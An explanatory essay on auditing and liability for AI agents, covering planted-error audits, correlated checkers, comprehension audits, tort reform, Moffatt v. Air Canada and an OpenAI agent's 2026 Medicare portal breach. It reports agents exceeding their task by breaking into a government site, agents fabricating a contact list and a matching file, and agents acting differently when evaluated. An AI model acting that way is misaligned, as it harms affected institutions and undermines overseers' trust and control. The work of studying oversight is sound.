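Suppose the retailer plants 20 bad refunds in the queue over a month, with safeguards so that none goes through, and reviewers catch 12 of them. If they also find six real errors a day, the queue probably contains about 10 a day, since they catch 60%. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, and the true number could be from about 7 to 17. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, reviewers will seem to catch a larger share of errors than they really do, and the estimate will be too low.

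Planted errors are even more useful for testing the automated checker. If the checker misses one serious error a day, a random check of 300 of the actions it passed would catch such an error less than once every 300 days. With 200 planted errors, the retailer could estimate the miss rate in an afternoon. It would still need the random check, because it can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

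Asking reviewers how confident they are is no substitute for random audit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment where 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. The paper also compares two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An agent's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human review it needs, presumably because some systems make it easier to tell which cases they got wrong.

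### One mistake in thousands of places

Copies of one AI model tend to misread a returns policy in the same way, and this correlated error can repeat thousands of times if nobody notices. Once someone does, the retailer can search the logs for every customer who asked about returns and correct those cases. It can also change the instructions for every copy the same day, whereas the patent office has to coach its examiners one at a time.

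A fix can also prevent errors that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, with artificial attacks. Anthropic then improved the checker, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved checker stopped about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had stopped. An organisation therefore has to test again after a fix to find out what the fix may have broken.

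One successful rerun does not prove that a fix works, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on office tasks such as updating contracts. On one task, the agent caused damage in 4 of 32 runs, so a single test would have shown no damage seven times out of eight. Several other tasks had no damage in eight runs, which still allows a true damage rate of up to 37%.

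Audit results also go out of date when the model changes. Caputo proposes that if a government agency's update to an AI system in effect changes the rule the system applies, the agency should have to go through the legal process for changing a rule. He expects audits of whole systems to save work overall, because one audit can support many decisions. But this depends on the system staying the same for long enough. If the retailer switches models every month, it can collect at most 9,000 random checks on each model, which is too few to show that a model makes fewer than about 33 serious errors a day.

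### Checkers with the same blind spots

The cheapest checker is often another copy of the agent's own model, which may miss the same errors. A study of more than 350 language models, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

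| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and agent share | Who could secretly falsify the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, before it commits the record |
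| 3 | A body appointed and paid by a third party, with a right of access | No AI components | Nobody, unless the security hardware fails |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the company's own model on the agent's own account of its work, the audit gets a 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much a weak audit might catch. Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have causes that also affect a checker from the same model family. The checker then catches 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. If the internal audit team reports 60% of what the checker finds, it reports 5.9% of the faults the agent missed. They chose these inputs rather than measuring them, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

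Adding more checkers of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If *n* checkers have misses with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand checkers are worth no more than two. Using different brands is only a partial remedy, as another study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. Where a fixed rule can settle the question, such as whether a refund exceeds the original payment, ordinary code is better because it shares no model with the agent.

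Arslan's simulation suggests that an auditor can be useful even when it runs the same model as the agent it checks. When the model had to decide a case and audit its own decision in one step, it flagged a problem less than 1% of the time. A separate auditor running the same model flagged 7% to 62% of decisions, depending on the rule, though some of those flags may have been wrong.

Different models can also mislead one another if they share evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which agents from several companies were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A checker needs evidence that the agents did not produce, just as someone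 checking a Robodebt notice needed payslips.

### Making a finding count

Danish taxpayers reported more income after an audit, or even after a letter threatening one. An agent has no money to lose and does not fear an audit as a taxpayer does, so an audit improves its work only if somebody acts on the findings. The developer can retrain the model. The retailer usually can't, but it can rewrite the agents' instructions, remove their permission to issue refunds above $200, or give reviewers the power to stop the agents and reverse their actions.

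Audits can still influence the people who run the agents. Suppose the retailer decides in advance that two serious errors in a month of random checks will suspend the fleet's power to issue refunds until somebody finds the cause. This would happen in about 23% of months at the usual ten errors a day, and in about 94% at 50 a day. The manager responsible for the fleet then has a reason to prevent errors, but also a reason to argue that a borderline case was not serious, so somebody else should classify the errors.

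Surprise still matters in audits of agents, more for observing their normal behaviour than for deterrence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an agent may adapt its behaviour if it knows it is being evaluated. Sampling ordinary work after the agent has finished avoids alerting it.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits of the people who direct agents, for companies that develop advanced AI and use agents to do much of the research. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and asks the people who directed it and accepted the result to explain it. They have to answer for the work, however much of it the agents did.

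The auditors, ideally outsiders working inside the company, first study the code and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. No one person has to know everything, but somebody must be able to explain each important part. That person must have understood it when they approved it, and must say if they learned something afterwards. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

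A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Missing the meeting leads to the same pause. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

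Individuals face no discipline or bad performance reviews for failing the audit, which judges understanding rather than the quality of the work. In one of the proposal's fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands what it left out.

Auditors would choose some cases because they were important or showed signs that nobody had read them, and others at random. After studying the records, auditors could drop a case from the first group if they wrote down why, but they could not drop a randomly chosen one. The table shows how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure.

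| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Auditing 17 pieces of work can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but it can't rule out a smaller one. If only 5% of work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 42% chance of finding no failures. If all 17 pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

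Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the company's staff time. Setting up the auditors' access would cost extra. At that rate, the 90 audits in the table would take about 4,100 hours, so doing them every quarter would require nearly eight full-time auditors. A large AI company could easily afford this, but the auditors would have to be the kind of experts AI companies compete to hire.

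Teams might also cram for the meeting or memorise answers written by AI. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the promise not to punish individuals reduces the temptation. But a failed audit can delay a release, so managers still have a strong reason to want a pass. The auditors may also want to please the company if it pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour mandatory audits by outsiders the company does not choose.

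Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Even a trial might not show whether they work, because a run of passes could mean that the staff understand their work or that the questions are too easy. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their proposed trial could not tell these apart. The company could test the questions by borrowing the idea of planted errors: it could send a few people to answer questions about work they had no part in, without telling the auditors, and see whether they fail.

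## Liability and signatures applied to AI agents

An audit can show that an agent made a mistake, but it does not compensate the person the mistake hurt. In offices where no one can read everything, liability has worked best when it fell on someone who could prevent the error or afford to pay for it. WorldCom's banks could have asked about the suspiciously low line costs, and they had enough money to compensate investors. The officer who certified $850,000 in payments to a thief could also have prevented the loss, but could not have repaid it.

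Signatures have been most useful when the signer had time to check, knew the relevant facts and could refuse. The State Department officer who refused to pay for the embassy pets' flights met all three conditions. Army captains did not, because they had only 256 days to complete 297 days of training, but many certified the training anyway.

An AI agent has no money to lose, so companies and people have to bear the liability and provide the signature. Legislators are still working out which ones.

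### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers should pay for the harm their systems do. He compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger injures a neighbour, its owner has to pay, however good the cage was. American law applies strict liability to activities like these, which are uncommon and can cause great harm even when the people doing them are careful.

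The comparison fits the companies that train frontier models better than it fits their customers. Only a few companies train such models, and they cannot reliably predict what a new one will do. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds is doing something common, and most of the agent's mistakes cost a few dollars.

In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also argues that current American law is too weak because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. To prove negligence, a victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. With an AI model, even the developer may not know what change in training would have prevented the harm, and the victim cannot see the developer's records.

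Negligence law also does little to limit the amount of risky activity. An agent might earn its deployer (the organisation that puts it to work) $50,000 a year but, despite every reasonable precaution, cost strangers $80,000. A careful deployer owes nothing under negligence law, so it keeps the agent running. Under strict liability, it would lose $30,000 a year and switch the agent off. But strict liability has this effect only if victims find out who harmed them and can prove it. A deployer that expects to pay for one error in ten would set aside $8,000 a year and keep the agent running.

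The largest disasters are the hardest to deter, because no company could pay for them. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, discusses his solution, which is to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and a one in a thousand chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. The disaster's expected cost is $10 million. A court could make the developer face that cost by adding punitive damages to the smaller case, equal to

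(0.000001 × $10 trillion) ÷ 0.001 = $10 billion.

But a jury would have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, and if its estimate is ten times too high, the award will be ten times too high as well. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's compensation. If the smaller accident did $1 million of damage, this award would be 10,000 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that its proposed reforms are much more controversial than its account of existing law, but says most critics doubt the catastrophic risk or the politics, not the reasoning.

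If a human clerk carelessly cancels a customer's order, the employer often has to pay. An AI agent is not an employee, so if it makes the same mistake, the customer may have to prove that the company itself was careless. A company could then reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an agent that makes the same mistakes. Legislators could close this gap by making companies that deploy agents strictly liable for any act by an agent that would count as careless if a person did it, but not for every result that disappoints someone.

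### Firms that cannot pay and firms that share the blame

Strict liability does little to compensate victims when the deployer can't cover their losses. If a two-person travel agency has $30,000 in the bank and its AI agent wrongly cancels $200,000 worth of flights, the passengers will recover at most 15% of their losses.

Insurance is the usual remedy. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses making it compulsory for training and deploying advanced AI. A later version of his framework, presented in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. For deployers, the amount could depend on what the agent can do, so a travel agency would need less cover for an agent that can only draft emails than for one that can cancel tickets.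 An insurer would also have a reason to check the agency's controls. But insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, and an agency may switch models every few months.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply product liability law to AI systems, including liability for defective design and failure to warn, according to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's guide, explains that if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may have to pay in its place. The deployer could then claim the developer's share back from it, but that right is worth little against a company that has no money or that American courts cannot reach.

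A single error can also involve several firms. When a travel agency's agent negotiates with an airline's agent, the two may run on models from different developers and use tools from other suppliers. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can come from interactions between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". They distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems governed by several organisations under agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents.

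A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, would allow joint and several liability among the firms in an AI model's value chain. A passenger who loses $10,000 could then collect all of it from any one of the liable firms, which would have to recover the others' shares. The problem of many hands would remain, but solving it would fall to the firms, which have the logs. The drawback is that claimants will go after the richest firm even if it contributed little.

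Developers may try to avoid liability through their contracts. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute would make frontier developers strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to cover a developer's liability. Without such a rule, a developer could require this coverage in its standard terms, and customers who cannot change the model would have to pay. But the rule would also prevent some reasonable bargains, such as a large bank accepting the risk of an unusual use in return for a lower price.

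### Will liable companies keep quiet?

A company that has to pay for its agents' errors has a reason to hide them. Let *L* be what an incident costs a company that reports it, *q* the chance that outsiders discover an unreported one, and *F* the extra penalty for having hidden it. Hiding costs *q* × (*L* + *F*) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if

*F* > *L* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

If the incident costs $10 million and outsiders would discover one in five such incidents, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $40 million. If they would discover half, the penalty has to exceed only $10 million.

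Reporters sometimes expose hidden incidents. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Embarrassment alone could explain OpenAI's silence, so the case doesn't prove that the company feared having to pay.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from liability if they disclose how they trained their models and what specifications the models should follow (VentureBeat, 2025). Relief for certifying officers similarly protects those who can show their records. But a description of a model's training would not tell an airline passenger that an agent had cancelled her ticket, and the shield could take away her right to compensation. It would be fairer to preserve her claim and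 reduce only the state's penalties for companies that report promptly.

### Who pays for one wrong payment?

A property company uses an AI agent to return tenants' deposits, and the agent sends Maria's $2,400 to a stranger. Under the military's rule of strict liability with relief, the official who certified the payment owes the money unless he can prove he took care.

The rule needs one change before it can apply here. When the government relieves an officer, it forgives a debt to itself. But if a court relieved the property company, Maria would bear a loss she could not have prevented. The company should therefore pay her immediately, whatever went wrong, and then try to recover the money from the stranger. Relief should affect only who bears the cost after that.

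| Cause of the error | Who should bear any loss that remains |
|---|---|
| A manager switched off the check on bank details to save time | The property company, which may discipline the manager |
| The check worked, but a thief had falsified the bank's own records | The property company, but the employee in charge of the agent gets relief |
| The developer's update made the agent mix up accounts, and the developer knew but gave no warning | The developer, which repays the property company |

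To get relief, the employee would need evidence from before the payment. He could show that ordinary software compared the account number with the one in the tenancy file, that the agent could not edit that file, and that the log shows Maria's payment passed this check. GAO expects certifying officers to see a review of their payment system at least once a year. He should also have a test of the agent's current model, because last year's review may have covered a model the company no longer uses. He should have asked the bank to recall the money as soon as he learned of the mistake.

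This is a manageable burden for $2,400. If the same fault misdirects 3,000 deposits, the company owes $7.2 million, and whether tenants get their money depends on its insurance.

### The law in December 2026

Courts and legislators have so far dealt with only parts of the problem. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

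In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees. Joseph Pintarich had also relied on a message that no official had read, but the Australian Taxation Office was able to disown it because the legal power involved required an official's decision. Air Canada was not exercising such a power, so it could not use the same defence.

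In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case is not an example of strict liability. The failure was easy to establish because the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot's answer. It will often be harder to establish a lack of reasonable care when an agent does something unexpected. The decision also does not bind other courts.

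California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume some of these if the case is too technical or the manufacturer withholds evidence. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, so Maria could not use it to recover her deposit.

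The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

| | Who may have to pay | Must the victim prove carelessness? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The company that uses the chatbot | Yes | Decided in February 2024 |
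| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Depends on the type of claim | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | No, but she must show a defect | Applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer | Not yet settled | Draft |

None of these measures makes a deployer strictly liable for an agent's ordinary financial mistakes, which are probably the commonest kind.

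### The nearest human

Inside a company, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the agent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over a technology but takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

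One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes rather than the automation that had left them unprepared.

The person nearest to an accident sometimes deserves the blame they get. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. She could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez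 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

A developer who clicks "approve" on an agent's request could be in a similar position. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the dangerous command they saw. Before an employer blames a developer for approving such a command, it should plant similar ones in her colleagues' queues, at the same pace and with the same information. If most of them also approve the commands, whoever designed the job is at fault.

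Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, cite Elish's warning and similarly conclude that a person's ability to oversee a system depends on its design, so an organisation has to specify and test for that ability before buying the system. They add that good design makes it possible to assign responsibility fairly, but someone still has to assign it.

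### Owners, earned authority and signed controls

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to name one owner for each agent. Amazon already holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for it. Naming an owner saves time when something goes wrong, and it prevents disputes like the one between the Pentagon and its contractor over who was responsible for the F-35's spare parts. But an owner who cannot pause the agent or restrict its permissions only takes the blame for failures he had little power to prevent. When an owner changes jobs, ownership has to pass to someone else, preferably after an inspection like the one an incoming Army commander makes before she signs for a company's equipment. The Army also holds people at several levels responsible for a single radio, and in the same way, naming an owner should not excuse the manager who gave him 200 agents to watch.

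Another possibility is earned authority, in which an agent gets more freedom as its record improves, as a patent examiner does. A company could base the agent's payment limit on random checks of its work. If *n* checks find no errors, the error rate is unlikely to be much above 3 ÷ *n*. If each error could lose a whole payment, and the company will accept an expected loss of $1 per payment, the agent should make payments alone only up to about *n* ÷ 3 dollars. The limit would be $100 after 300 clean checks, $1,000 after 3,000 and $10,000 after 30,000.

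At three minutes each, 30,000 checks take 1,500 hours, and the company may well have changed models by then. A new model should start again from a lower limit, just as a new examiner does not inherit a predecessor's authority to sign. The calculation also assumes that large payments go wrong no more often than small ones, but fraudsters prefer large ones. The company should therefore check some payments at each new level before it lets the agent make them alone. Many Claude Code users extend the program's authority without measuring its record when they tell it to stop asking about a whole class of commands.

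When the patent office promotes examiners, it also cuts the time they get to examine each application. A company that gives an AI agent more authority should not make the same mistake by cutting the time its staff spend checking the agent's work.

When an agent takes nine million actions in a quarter, too many for anyone to sign for, a manager can still sign for the controls on them. She would certify, for example, that the agent cannot change bank details, that the random checks took place, and that she has seen the results. American chief executives sign something similar about their companies' internal controls. If the agent then makes a mistake, investigators would check whether her statement was true. They can establish that from the test records more reliably than they could reconstruct what she was thinking when she clicked "approve".

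Such certificates can come to mean as little as the Army's training reports. The manager must not lose her bonus for reporting that only 85% of the checks took place. She should also see the evidence herself instead of relying on certificates from her subordinates. Each irreversible action still needs its own signature, but only if such actions are rare enough for someone to read each request properly.

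### What to delegate, and to whom

American administrative law offers some guidance on which decisions an AI agent should make. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) starts from the fact that government agencies often know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and may pursue their own aims. AI systems could pose the same two problems for their overseers.

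Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. By analogy, "handle refunds" is too vague a mandate for an AI agent. "Refund unopened goods within 30 days, up to $200" limits the agent and gives a reviewer a standard for checking its actions. Caputo suggests leaving some decisions largely to humans, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military.

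When an agency does make a decision, courts check whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not excuses it thought of later. Caputo would hold AI systems to the same standard. For instance, an AI company might let a model decide where to look for dangerous flaws in the company's products, but require it to explain its choices and get a person's approval for very large changes.

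A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any decision, whether or not that reason played a part in it. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's workings and its written reasoning could eventually give overseers better evidence than they have about human officials. Until then, a reviewer should trust an agent's explanation only as far as she can check it against the file. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and its examples concern decisions about governing AI, not routine payments.

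Schmitz and Bryson ask who can belong to a chain of responsibility. A bureaucracy controls its officials by rewarding and punishing them, which works because people care about things like rank, income and staying out of prison. A developer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but anyone with access can remove that response or erase the system's memory. Schmitz and Bryson compare deleting a misbehaving program to swatting a fly, which stops the fly but doesn't hold it responsible.

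Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that lets responsibility disappear because people treat a machine as a moral agent. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would have created one. They worry that companies can encourage ethics sinks by making their products seem human, and they want any institution that permits them to be seen as evidently negligent.

They propose three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. Clear and fair lines of accountability must run between humans, the people who work with a system must be able to verify that it works correctly, and the system must not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to look after the public's long-term interests. The last condition matters partly because some officials will question an instruction or report a scandal when others would not, and an office that replaces them with copies of one model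 may lose that safeguard.

The condition about verification is harder to meet than they suggest. They argue that people can always judge a bureaucratic system by its inputs and outputs, even without understanding its workings. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and check whether the program is right. But she has no time to do this for 100,000 documents. In practice she can verify a sample, so her responsibility for the rest has to depend on how well she chose the sample and what she did about the errors in it.

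### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI had both built and deployed the model, so no one had to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer. Even so, the Australian government heard nothing for almost three months.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another Australian body, the agent turned to a Medicare statistics portal, where it found a way to run its own instructions on the server. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that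 the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

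OpenAI found the breach while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited about four weeks before emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Australia does not seem to have had a law that clearly required OpenAI to report the incident by any deadline. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within a set time. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known by mid-August. But that deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when evidence of the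 breach sat unread in OpenAI's logs. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they work.

The review also criticised the government, whose incident procedures assume a malicious attacker. Officials did not recognise early on that an agent exceeding its task raised wider questions. A duty to report is of limited use if staff check the inbox for reports once a day.

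OpenAI eventually had to explain itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and apologised for its response. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

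Those are the forum and the explanation that Mark Bovens's definition of accountability requires. However, Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach, and ministers were unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The forum could ask questions only because OpenAI had told it about the breach, and it relied on OpenAI for many of the answers.

Liability law does little in a case like this. The government lost staff time, but the data was not very sensitive, and officials have since published it. Strict liability would have made OpenAI pay for the clean-up, a trivial sum for a company of its size. A penalty based on the loss would be just as small, so any serious penalty has to be for the break-in or the delay.

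Criminal law may not fit either, because computer crimes usually require a person who intended to gain access, and ministers said nobody had asked the agent to do so. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that do not report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

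Much will depend on who has to prove that the steps were reasonable. If prosecutors must show what OpenAI should have done differently, they will need records that only OpenAI has. If OpenAI must show it took care, as a certifying officer must, it has a reason to keep those records and read them sooner.
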